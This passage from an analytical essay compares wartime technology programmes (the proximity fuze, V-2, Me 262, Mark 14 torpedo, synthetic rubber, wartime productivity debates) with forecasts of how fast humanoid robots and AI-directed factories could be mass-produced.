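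The cruiser USS *Helena* used the new fuze to shoot down a Japanese bomber in January 1943. American factories made about 22 million fuzes for around $1 billion, and the price fell from $732 each in 1942 to $18 in 1945. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the price by 20 percent, a fall that large takes 16 or 17 doublings, which is about the number between the 200th fuze and the 22 millionth.

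In the summer of 1944 the fuze helped British and American gunners defend London against the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried a bomb. Over four weeks, the share of targets the guns destroyed rose from about a quarter to more than three-quarters. New radar and automatic aiming equipment also contributed to this rise.

Armies and navies adopted the fuze quickly partly because it fitted existing shells and guns and removed a step from the gunner's job. Radar, by contrast, had needed filter rooms, telephone lines and years of exercises.

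### The V-2 and the Me 262

Germany's V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. The German army began developing rockets in 1932. The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942 and went into action in September 1944. It carried a one-ton warhead about 200 miles and came down faster than sound, so there was no defence against it after launch.

Germany fired about 3,200 V-2 rockets, mostly at London and Antwerp. Together they carried less explosive than the RAF dropped on Dortmund on a single day in March 1945, and they were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. They killed at least 5,000 people, most of them civilians, but did not noticeably slow the Allied advance.

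The V-2 programme cost roughly $500 million in wartime dollars, about a quarter as much as the atomic bomb, but Germany's economy was much smaller than America's. After British bombers attacked the research centre in August 1943, the SS moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen and used concentration camp prisoners as slave labour. About 60,000 people passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camps and some 20,000 died, perhaps half of them in connection with the rocket. Any account of how quickly Germany got the V-2 into production has to include the slave labour and these deaths.

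The Messerschmitt Me 262 was a better idea. It was about 100 miles an hour faster than the best Allied piston-engined fighters. It first flew on jet power alone in July 1942 but did not reach combat until the summer of 1944. Its engines were not ready for mass production until 1944, so it would have been late even without Adolf Hitler's insistence on using it as a bomber. Popular accounts often blame that decision, which did cause some delay.

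The hottest parts of a jet engine need metals that keep their strength at high temperatures. The first versions of the Me 262's engine used a lot of nickel and other scarce metals. Germany could not spare these, so engineers redesigned the engine to use mostly ordinary steel with a protective coating, and cooled the turbine blades with air. The redesign made the engine cheap to produce, but it usually lasted only 10 to 25 hours. It could also catch fire or cut out if the pilot moved the throttle too quickly. Britain had better access to nickel, and the engines of its first jet fighter, the Meteor, could run for 180 hours between overhauls.

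German factories built about 1,400 Me 262s. Only a couple of hundred were in service at any one time, since Germany was running out of fuel, trained pilots and safe airfields. It was also short of nickel, which more urgency could not have supplied.

### A torpedo that nobody had tested properly

None of these excuses applies to the Mark 14 torpedo, the main weapon of American submarines in the Pacific. The navy had designed it in peacetime, and the country had plenty of money and metal. Crews reported failures from December 1941, but the navy did not correct the last major fault until the autumn of 1943.

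There were three main faults, and each one made the others harder to find:

1. The torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its setting, so it often passed under the target.
2. Its magnetic exploder, which was supposed to go off beneath a ship's hull, often went off too early or not at all.
3. Its contact exploder, the backup, had a firing pin that tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. A perfect shot was therefore more likely to fail than a poor one.

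The navy's Bureau of Ordnance designed the torpedoes, tested them and judged the complaints about them. Before the war it ran very few tests with live warheads, because torpedoes were expensive, and it kept the magnetic exploder so secret that few crews had trained with it. When the torpedoes missed, the bureau blamed the crews.

In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in Western Australia, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net and measured how deep the holes were. The bureau accepted the result in August. Admiral Chester Nimitz did not order Pacific Fleet submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder until June 1943. A month later the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese tanker, then hit it with one torpedo after another that did not explode. Lockwood's men fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped others from a crane, and within weeks they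 found the problem with the firing pin.

The tests were cheap, and the navy could have done them all before the war. Officers at sea were desperate for a fix, but the people who could change the design did not have to use the weapon. Blackett's scientists, by contrast, worked alongside the commanders they advised.

### Why a list of successes misleads

| | Principle known | Working prototype | First operational use | Use at scale | After 1945 |
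|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1938–39 | July 1945 | August 1945 | Not during the war | US and Soviet stockpiles |
| Proximity fuze | 1939–40 | January 1942 | January 1943 | 1944 | Standard ammunition |
| V-2 | 1920s | October 1942 | September 1944 | Late 1944 | Basis for US and Soviet missiles |
| Me 262 | 1930 | July 1942 | Summer 1944 | Never in large numbers | Jets replaced piston fighters |
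| Mark 14 torpedo | 1860s | Early 1930s | December 1941 | 1942, but unreliable until late 1943 | In US service for decades |

People remember the atomic bomb, penicillin and the Liberty ships as examples of what urgency can achieve because they worked. Judging urgency by these examples creates a selection problem. Suppose governments start ten urgent projects, of which four succeed in three years and six are late, useless or abandoned. A writer who looks only at the four will conclude that an urgent project takes three years, but an official choosing a project at the start has only a 40 percent chance of getting that result.

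The examples used for AI have the same bias. Fighter planes, tanks and synthetic rubber, which Denain and Rivière use as precedents for robots, all reached mass production. These examples are reasonable for estimating how fast factories can expand once a design works, but less helpful for judging how likely a design is to work or whether anyone will find it useful. For that, the list would also need to include the codebreaking machines that failed and the wartime attempts to synthesize penicillin.

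A fairer sample would cover everything governments tried. A good first step would be to count how many of the research contracts Bush's agency signed led to equipment the armed forces relied on.

Urgency may still have helped the programs that failed. The Me 262 went from its first jet flight to combat in two years, which was fast, and in peacetime an army might never have paid for the V-2. But extra effort could not make the V-2 a sensible weapon or supply the nickel the Me 262 needed, and it did not make the Bureau of Ordnance listen to complaints about its torpedoes.

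### A Manhattan Project for AI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at every kind of thinking. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. A journalist's critique, *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* (2024), called the commission's evidence "threadbare".

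The comparison has since become common in government. According to the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), she argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that the US government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. She finds one similarity useful. Just as an American president can order a nuclear attack alone, the heads of a few companies can decide to release AI models that might eventually harm millions of people. But nobody ever released the atomic bomb to the public, and the harm from AI would come later, when other people misuse the models.

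The economic historian Adam Tooze objects to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project because of how AI companies raise money. In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), an October issue of the newsletter Chartbook, he describes AI as "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". Roosevelt could have cancelled the project without causing a stock market crash, whereas a sudden halt to AI investment might well cause one. Tooze also thinks historical comparisons are too comforting, because people already know that the earlier story ended without a nuclear war.

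The difference in scale supports Tooze. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes an estimate that investment in data centres and related AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of American GDP a year. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of GDP in 1944, its most expensive year. As a share of GDP, the AI investment is about nine times as large as the Manhattan Project was in 1944, but only a twelfth as large as American defence spending that year.

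Defenders of the comparison have some good replies. Private companies did much of the work in the 1940s too. DuPont built the plutonium plants, and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran the electromagnetic plant that enriched uranium. The commission's case also depends on the danger of coming second, which remains even if investors are paying. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, keeps the comparison but draws a different lesson from it, taking the Manhattan Project as evidence that scientists have real influence over what they build and therefore a moral responsibility for it.

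The first reply is weaker than it looks, because DuPont agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. AI companies and their investors expect large profits. Tooze is right that the incentives differ, but this mainly affects how hard it would be to stop. Funding matters more for speed, because the bomb project was short of money until 1941 and the leading AI companies are not. A government could still help them by giving them priority for electricity or equipment, but it could not repeat the jump in funding from $6,000 to $2 billion.

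The Manhattan Project is also a precedent for building something, but hardly one for adoption. The army needed only a few specially trained bomber crews to use the bomb, and no factory or tax office had to change its routine.

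## What the wartime cases have in common and where they differ

Income tax withholding forced offices to change their routine, but employers went from the first wartime deductions to withholding the ordinary income tax in six months. Operations research took about four years to spread from one RAF headquarters to commands at home and overseas. The table gives the five dates for these and 17 other cases, and the approximate time from a working prototype to use at scale.

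| Case | Principle known | Working prototype | First operational use | Use at scale | Years from prototype to scale | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers on a moving line | 1913 | 1939 | September 1942 | Spring 1944 | 4 | Ended |
| Prefabricated cargo ships | 1918 | 1941 | December 1941 | 1943 | 2 | Most yards closed |
| Synthetic tyre rubber | 1929 | 1937 | 1939 (Germany), 1942–43 (US) | 1944 (US) | 7 | Lasted |
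| Penicillin | 1928 | 1940 | 1943 | 1944 | 4 | Lasted |
| Chain Home radar | 1925 | June 1935 | 1938 | 1939–40 | 4 | Replaced in the 1950s |
| Airborne microwave radar | Early 1930s | March 1941 | April 1942 | Spring 1943 | 2 | Lasted |
| Operations research | First World War | 1936–38 | 1939 | 1943 | 6 | Lasted on a smaller scale |
| Bombe | 1938 | March 1940 | August 1940 | 1943 | 3 | No civilian use |
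| Colossus | Early 1930s (counters), 1942 (method) | December 1943 | February 1944 | 1944–45 | 1 | Mostly destroyed |
| ENIAC | Early 1930s (counters), 1942 (plan) | Autumn 1945 | December 1945 | Never | – | Led to later computers |
| Controlled Materials Plan | By 1942 | December 1941 | April 1943 | July 1943 | 1.5 | Ended, revived in 1951 |
| National accounts in war planning | 1934 | 1940 | February 1942 | Late 1942 | 2 | Lasted |
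| Consumer rationing | First World War | 1940 | January 1942 | Spring 1943 | 3 | Almost all ended in 1945 |
| Tax withholding | 1862 | 1937 | January 1943 | July 1943 | 6 | Lasted |
| Atomic bomb | 1938–39 | July 1945 | August 1945 | Not during the war | – | Lasted |
| Proximity fuze | 1939–40 | January 1942 | January 1943 | 1944 | 2 | Lasted |
| V-2 | 1920s | October 1942 | September 1944 | Late 1944 | 2 | Led to later missiles |
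| Me 262 | 1930 | July 1942 | Summer 1944 | Never | – | Other jets followed |
| Mark 14 torpedo | 1860s | Early 1930s | December 1941 | 1942, reliable from late 1943 | Over 10 | Lasted |

In 15 of the 19 cases, somebody knew the principle before Germany invaded Poland. For Colossus and ENIAC, engineers already had electronic counters but no plan for either machine. By the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, 12 of the 19 cases had a working prototype.

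The emergency mostly shortened the time from prototype to use at scale. For the 16 cases that reached scale, the median was about three years from prototype and little more than one year from first operational use. American factories took 36 years to go from the first electric motor to majority use. That comparison overstates how much faster wartime adoption was, though, because "at scale" is a looser standard for a weapon, and Colossus met it with ten machines in one place.

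Production sped up more reliably than invention or reorganization. Factories turned out aircraft, cargo ships, penicillin and fuzes in enormous quantities once they had a design that worked. Spending on laboratory research was much less certain to produce results, and hundreds of chemists failed to synthesize penicillin. Reorganization was the least predictable of the three. The American government needed three years to find a decent way to divide up metal, but only months to have employers collect a new tax.

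### How much faster production grew

Denain and Rivière compare annual production multipliers before and after a demand shock for six products, four of them from the Second World War. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After divided by before | Doubling time after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 |
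| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 | 5 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 | 16 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 |

(FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.)

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks like these made production growth 1.4 to 2.2 times faster in "the most comparable cases". This figure is the ratio of two annual growth multipliers, not the total increase in output, so its effect compounds. At a multiplier of 2.8 a year, fighter production grows 22-fold in three years, whereas at 1.25 it would only have about doubled. The ratio of those multipliers is 2.24, so after three years the shock has made output about 11 times (2.24 cubed) what it would have been.

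Denain and Rivière do not list the most comparable cases, but rubber and drones both fall outside the range. Leaving out rubber is reasonable, because its output started near zero. Leaving out drones is harder to justify, because they are one of the types of robot whose future output Denain and Rivière want to estimate. The drone figure may be low partly because it covers the whole world, while most of the extra demand came from Russia and Ukraine. With all six cases, the range is 1.2 to 4.7.

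The starting rates may also be unrepresentative. American tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year before the shock, well above a normal peacetime rate, so the acceleration would look larger if measured against a quieter period.

### Was the United States a special case?

Three of the four Second World War products in that table are American. The United States started with idle workers and factories and was an ocean away from the fighting, advantages that most countries at war lack.

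Idle workers explain less of the growth in wartime production than the usual account suggests. Unemployment was still 10.9 percent in May 1940, according to the monthly series in Rockoff (2025), *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*. But Ilzetzki judges that the economy was close to full employment by late 1941. By then, according to Field (2025), *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, barely 5 percent of the real defence spending of 1940–45 had taken place, and factories had finished only one in 12 of the aircraft they would build in those years.

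Most of the arms production came after the slack in the economy had largely gone. It depended on longer hours, new plants, factories that had stopped making cars and refrigerators, and people who had not been looking for work before.

American households still gave up surprisingly little. In the figures Rockoff uses, real consumer spending fell from 1941 to 1942, then rose every year, and never dropped below its 1940 level. Higgs distrusts such figures. He argues in an essay for the Independent Institute that a wartime command economy cannot readily be compared with the years before or after it. His caution is fair, since families usually could not buy a new car at any official price. Even so, American civilians were much better off than people in the other warring countries.

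Safety from attack is harder to discount. German submarines stopped the tankers that carried oil from Texas and Louisiana to the East Coast, but nobody bombed Detroit. The value of this safety is clearest in comparison with countries that lacked it.

### Soviet factories on the move

After the German invasion of June 1941, the Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 factories by rail to the Volga, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia, most of them within five months. The tank works at Kharkov in Ukraine went to Nizhny Tagil in the Urals, where workers assembled their first tanks in December, largely from parts they had brought with them. The country had lost so many mines and mills that it made less than half as much steel in 1942 as in 1940.

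Soviet factories nevertheless built about 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1942, 3.7 times the roughly 6,600 they built in 1941. Output hardly changed in 1943. The average annual multiplier over the two years is 1.9, which matches Denain and Rivière's figure, but nearly all the growth came in the first year.

Much of the gain in production came from simple, stable designs. Soviet engineers kept the T-34 medium tank largely the same until early 1944 and concentrated on making it easier to build. They cut the amount of machining, introduced automatic welding, and for a time replaced the tank's rubber-rimmed wheels with steel ones because rubber was short. The labour needed for each tank roughly halved between 1941 and 1943. Ford, by contrast, spent much of the same period retooling to keep up with design changes to the B-24 bomber.

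Soviet national output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942 while arms production rose sharply, so the state had to take labour, food and fuel from the rest of the economy, and many people starved. American and British shipments of trucks, metals and food also helped by letting Soviet plants concentrate on weapons. A country without spare capacity or safety from attack can evidently multiply its output of a few weapons, but it probably cannot protect civilian living conditions at the same time.

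### Speer's armaments miracle

The traditional story about Germany resembles the American one. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, became armaments minister in February 1942, and by July 1944 the official index of arms output had more than tripled despite heavy bombing, growing about 60% a year. Speer credited his own reforms, which gave committees of industrialists more power and cut the number of weapon models.

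Later research has discredited much of this account. In an earlier book on the Nazi economy, Tooze points out that the index starts from a low point in early 1942 and that many of the new weapons came from plants Germany had begun building between 1939 and 1941. Speer also had more steel and more workers. By 1944 more than 7 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most under compulsion. Streb and Jonas Scherner, another economic historian, found that labour productivity in German arms production was already rising before Speer took office. Speer did not control aircraft production, a very large part of the total, until 1944.

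Speer's reforms may have helped a little, but new plants, accumulated experience and forced labour explain the timing of the rise in German arms output at least as well.

German arms output stalled between May 1943 and early 1944. Tooze attributes this to the bombing of the Ruhr, which disrupted supplies of steel and components. Other historians think the bombing had less effect. If Tooze is right, American factories benefited a good deal from being out of range of enemy bombers.

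### Bigger or better?

All three countries raised arms production largely by using more workers, metal, factories and equipment. Economic historians of the United States disagree sharply about whether mobilization also made industry more efficient.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, believes the war laid the foundations for the boom that followed. He argues that firms learned better methods under pressure and kept using them afterwards. "People do not forget," he writes, in a passage quoted in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018). On this view, firms throughout manufacturing learned as the Liberty shipyards did.

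In *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) finds the opposite: total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, and by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. At those rates, it was about 18 percent below its 1941 level in 1945 and 9 percent below in 1948. From 1929 to 1941, it had grown by about 3 percent a year.

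The calculation for 1941–48 subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output, giving labour a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

In Field's figures, output grew 1.98 percent a year, labour 1.94 percent and capital 6.75 percent:

1.98 − 0.7 × 1.94 − 0.3 × 6.75 = −1.40

Field's 2018 paper counted only privately owned factories and equipment, which grew by 3.9 percent a year. With that capital figure, the same calculation gives −0.55, so more than half of the measured decline comes from including government-owned plants.

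Many of those plants were of limited use in peacetime. *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?* (Jaworski and Yang, 2025) cites estimates that anywhere from 15 percent to three-quarters of wartime plant was reusable. A bomber factory that stands half empty in 1948 lowers measured productivity even if its workers are as good at their jobs as before. But this is not enough to defend Gordon's argument, because productivity fell even with the government's plants left out, and output per hour of work, which does not depend on the capital figures, grew by only 0.04 percent a year.

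### How a line can improve while its industry declines

Field's results are compatible with the steep fall in labour hours per bomber and with Ilzetzki's finding that larger orders made aircraft plants more productive, although they seem to conflict with both.

Field explains this by imagining an economy that makes only heavy bombers. In an example with invented numbers, a plant cuts the labour for each B-24 from 30,000 hours to 12,000. It then stops to retool for the larger B-29, which takes 90,000 hours at first and 40,000 in the end. Hours per plane would be falling on almost any day except during the changeover.

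Whether the industry has become more productive depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. The plant once needed 12,000 hours to build a B-24. It now needs 20,000 hours for the equivalent output if a B-29 is worth two B-24s, but only 10,000 if it is worth four. Real B-29s cost about three times as much as B-24s on average, but they could also fly further, carry more and reach Japan, and there was never a market price for those advantages.

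Something similar happened across manufacturing in 1942, when firms switched from products they had made for years to ones they had never made. They learned fast, but from a much worse starting point, and shortages and hoarding then held them back further.

The valuation problem also makes all year-by-year figures for the war unreliable. Weapons made up about 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944. Government statisticians had no good way to separate higher prices from better weapons, so in 1943 they assumed that munitions prices were flat. By 1944, more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production was based on hours worked, adjusted upward using mostly optimistic guesses about productivity. Field instead adjusts for inflation with consumer prices, but more or less concedes that this is also an odd way to value weapons. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is much more reliable because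 factories in both years made mostly civilian goods.

### Where the learning went

Field finds that wartime learning in the aircraft industry brought large gains in how to build a particular model, moderate gains in how to build aircraft in huge numbers, and almost none in how to run factories in general.

The first two kinds soon lost most of their value. American factories built more than 5,000 each of 21 aircraft types during the war, and had stopped making most of them by the end of 1945. The total number built of the later B-52 bomber was 742. Transport equipment other than cars, which includes aircraft and ships, rose from 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 percent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 percent in 1948. During the war, carmakers stopped designing new models for two and a half years, and the government banned the production of television sets.

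Some other parts of the economy did become more productive between 1941 and 1948, notably railways, wholesale and retail trade, and electricity and gas. The war had left them short of new equipment. This fits well with Ilzetzki's result that the most crowded aircraft plants improved most, since both had to get more out of what they already had. Ilzetzki also finds that aircraft plants with large wartime output patented more in the following decade, but only if they had been running close to capacity. This finding is some evidence that useful knowledge lasted beyond wartime production.

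A 2025 symposium on Field's book refined his argument more than it rebutted it. Its introduction, *Economics of the Second World War*, suggests testing the argument on other countries and says the American case is probably not an anomaly. According to Field's reply, Vincent Geloso offered supporting evidence from Canada. Peter Meyer, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, pointed out that capital is difficult to measure. Meyer also mentioned the argument that hiring more women, teenagers and older people lowered the workforce's average skill and experience. This matters because Field does not adjust for the quality of labour. Field answers that women were especially good at some kinds of assembly, and that men's prewar skills had lost much of their value. Gordon, who did not take part, remains unconvinced.

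Rockoff accepts that productivity declined but suspects that the war made engineers more confident and managers more willing to pay for their ideas. He tests this against the patent record of his father, a rubber chemist who advised the War Production Board. His father filed an average of 0.8 successful patents a year before Pearl Harbor, 0.5 during the war and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. None of the later patents seemed to use anything specific he had learned during the war, and Rockoff thinks the increase came mainly from the growth of his father's company. Confidence is a plausible mechanism, but it is nearly impossible to measure. Field replies that too much confidence may also have led to the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam.

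Rockoff's more useful point is that if American factories produced all those weapons through hard work and a great deal of money rather than a miracle, a government could do something similar again.

### Research left more behind than production

The research contracts of Vannevar Bush's agency, the OSRD, seem to have had a more lasting effect than the factories. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) matched the agency's contracts to patents. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

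Gross and Sampat compare clusters, each one technology in one county, such as electronics around Boston. Before the war, patenting grew at similar rates in the clusters that later got a lot of OSRD work and those that got none. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of American radar research, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell, and by 1960 had risen again to ten times their prewar level.

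Much of this growth came from newcomers rather than from the firms and inventors who had done the war work, which suggests that the contracts created places where other people wanted to do research. The local gains may therefore overstate the national gain, since a firm that moves to Boston takes its research away from somewhere else. Gross and Sampat partly answer this by showing that American patenting also rose relative to foreign patenting in the same technologies. But the war had wrecked many of America's rivals, which could also explain the difference. Patents are also a poor measure of productivity.

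Jaworski and Yang find a much smaller national effect for factories. They estimate that a wartime plant raised productivity in its county by about 10 percent, but that all the new plants together raised American workers' welfare by only 0.58 percent. A review on the economics site VoxEU likewise reports that war spending in the South had only a small long-run effect on Southern manufacturing.

The contrast makes sense because a jig for a B-24 wing is useless once nobody wants B-24s, but an engineer who has learned to work with microwaves can use that knowledge for other purposes.

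### What the fast cases shared

Cargo ships, penicillin, microwave radar, the proximity fuze, tax withholding and Soviet tanks were all produced or adopted quickly. In each case, people started with something that already worked, although the first proximity fuzes worked only half the time.

The wartime cases also had a buyer with the money and authority to commit before success was certain. The lack of such a buyer for synthetic rubber in the United States until Pearl Harbor delayed the American effort by more than a year.

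Rubber and penicillin makers could also expand their scarcest input or find a way around it, the former by using alcohol and the latter by using deep tanks. The makers of the Me 262 had no equally good substitute for nickel.

Keeping the design fixed helped a great deal with manufactured goods. The Liberty ship and the T-34 were crude in some ways, but their builders could repeat the same job thousands of times. Engineers could not fix the design of technology that was still improving quickly, such as radar, so they had to keep moving between the laboratory and the factory.

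Feedback mattered just as much. Commanders who took advice from operations research could soon see whether it was working and act on what they saw, but the crews who knew the Mark 14 torpedo was faulty could not change it.

Meeting these conditions did not guarantee a worthwhile result. The V-2 had a determined buyer, a working prototype and a factory, and it was still a terrible use of Germany's resources. The conditions are also drawn from cases that are famous because of how they ended, so the evidence for some of them might well be weaker across a fuller list of wartime projects.

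People adopted an innovation most quickly when it required little of them, as the fuze did of gunners, or when they had already learned most of what they needed to know, as payroll clerks and the RAF's radar operators had.

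## How fast robots and AI-run factories could spread under mobilization

A roughly human-shaped robot that could do most manual jobs would fit into existing factories with few changes, so factories might adopt it quickly. But manufacturers would first have to build millions of them. Forecasters who estimate how fast that could happen often start from Second World War mobilization, and their estimates range from a few million to a billion robots a year.

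### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent (much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) at the end of 2027. The United States and China then set up special economic zones where they waive most regulations and let the AI act as central planner. People who have lost their jobs build the factories, and the AI instructs them in every detail through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones use most of their new production capacity to build more capacity, and by the end of 2028 they are producing a million robots a month.

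Kokotajlo and colleagues model this on the conversion of car factories in the 1940s, but with superintelligences in charge. In a footnote, they say that the conversion in their scenario goes about five times faster, and that they are very uncertain about this.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Ford's Willow Run plant was making a bomber an hour three years after the government's first request. Alexander attributes this speed to almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. He expects a superintelligence to have all of these, with investors rushing to provide money and governments afraid of falling behind China. The factories would also be affordable, since in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American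 carmakers except Tesla combined.

The scenario then assumes that if officials in the 1940s could do it in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander is sceptical of this step, but says he can only object on the basis of "vague heuristics". The wartime cases and two detailed estimates of robot production allow a more specific test.

### A billion robots from car factories

The larger estimate comes from Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh roughly 1,500 kg each. Todd assumes that a humanoid robot weighs 80 kg and that converted car factories would be half as efficient, kilogram for kilogram, at making robots:

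90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 844 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the factories might reach that number in under five years. The calculation assumes the use of every car factory in the world, so car production would stop. A government could order that within its own borders, as the United States did in 1942, but no government could order it worldwide.

Todd expects enormous demand for robots because they should become cheap. If a humanoid costs $100,000 and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent, a thousandfold increase in production brings it down to about $10,000. The wartime data of Lafond and colleagues suggest that production experience might account for only half of such a fall, measured on a log scale. The same increase would then bring the cost down to about $33,000, and the rest of the saving would come with time. This hardly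 weakens Todd's case, because a $33,000 robot that worked day and night in place of someone earning $30 an hour would cover its purchase price in less than seven weeks.

The speed is harder to accept, because going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means growing tenfold every year. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, suggested roughly this rate in a reply to Todd after a quick look at wartime figures. He thought that combat aircraft production had risen tenfold in a year or two and then doubled every year. But according to the official history, American output of military aircraft only about doubled each year from 1940 to 1944. If robot output multiplied by 2.8 each year, as American fighter output did, Todd's increase would take 11 years.

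American output of the synthetic rubber Buna S grew about 14-fold a year from 1941 to 1944, and output of penicillin grew about 18-fold a year from 1943 to 1945. Both started from almost nothing, as humanoid robots do now, so a few years of tenfold growth are possible. But all the penicillin made in 1944 weighed about a ton, while the last tenfold step to a billion robots would require most of the capacity of the world's car industry.

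Todd also considers the case in which car factories prove unsuitable. Production that doubled every year would then take 17 years to reach a billion robots. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière count buildings and parts instead of kilograms. They estimate the world made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume people still run the factories and robots do not yet build robots.

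Building new factories would take much of the first year. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is possible in China if cost is no constraint. A new plant in a Western country usually takes more than two years, but a company can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers in total. That is modest by wartime standards, since the Willow Run bomber plant alone had 42,000.

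The tightest limit they find is on a part called a reducer. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and a reducer is a precise gearbox that trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million a year of one type, the planetary reducer, and each robot in Denain and Rivière's design uses six:

3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

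Even this assumes that robot makers get the entire supply. Reducer makers could expand fairly quickly because, unlike chipmakers, they do not need ultra-clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Other parts would then run short. Current production of torque sensors, for example, would be enough for only 1.25 million.

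They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and say that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Quadruped (four-legged) robots are a better test of the wartime growth rates, because companies already buy them for inspection and security work. Output was about 81,000 in 2025 and was doubling every 10 months, which is an annual production multiplier of 2.3. Denain and Rivière's historical cases suggest that a demand shock makes this multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times larger:

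| | Annual production multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Multiplied by 1.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 months |
| Multiplied by 2.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 months |

Denain and Rivière give a slightly wider range of 5 to 8 months. At the fastest of these rates, quadruped makers would need the world's entire current output of planetary reducers within a year and a half. That output is enough for about 750,000 quadrupeds a year. After that, quadruped production could grow only as fast as reducer production.

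### Why the estimates differ a hundredfold

| Forecast | Starting point | Yearly output | Time allowed | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Sudden demand for capable robots | 5–10 million humanoids | 3 years | People |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | 12 million robots of various kinds | 1 year | Superintelligence |
| Todd | Capable robots, converted car factories | About 0.8 billion humanoids | Under 5 years | People |
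| Kokotajlo's reply to Todd | Superintelligence | 1 billion humanoids | About 1 year | Superintelligence |

Todd's figure is 84 to 169 times as high as Denain and Rivière's, partly because Todd allows more time. If output kept growing 2.8-fold a year for two more years, Denain and Rivière's 5 to 10 million humanoids would become 39 to 78 million, and Todd's figure would be 11 to 22 times as high.

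Most of the rest comes from measuring capacity by weight. Todd's robots would need about 5 billion planetary reducers a year, nearly 1,700 times current output. Carmakers cut gears for transmissions, so some of their machinery might be useful, but a plant that can stamp and weld a ton of steel cannot necessarily make 80 kg of precise joints. American carmakers had the same problem when they switched to aircraft engines and needed thousands of new machine tools. Denain and Rivière's approach therefore seems much more reliable for the first few years.

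Who directs the work explains why *AI 2027* reaches a similar output to Denain and Rivière's in a third of the time. Todd's higher figure must have another explanation, because his five-year estimate leaves out any help from AI. The robots in *AI 2027* also don't have to be humanoids. The world already makes 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners, so how hard it is to make a million a month depends heavily on what the robots can do.

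One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects a much slower pace, with 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. He compares robots with Waymo's driverless taxis, which work but are still spreading slowly because factories and regulatory approval take time. His estimate is a reasonable guess for peacetime, but a government in an emergency could waive the approvals and pay for the factories.

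### Robots that build robots

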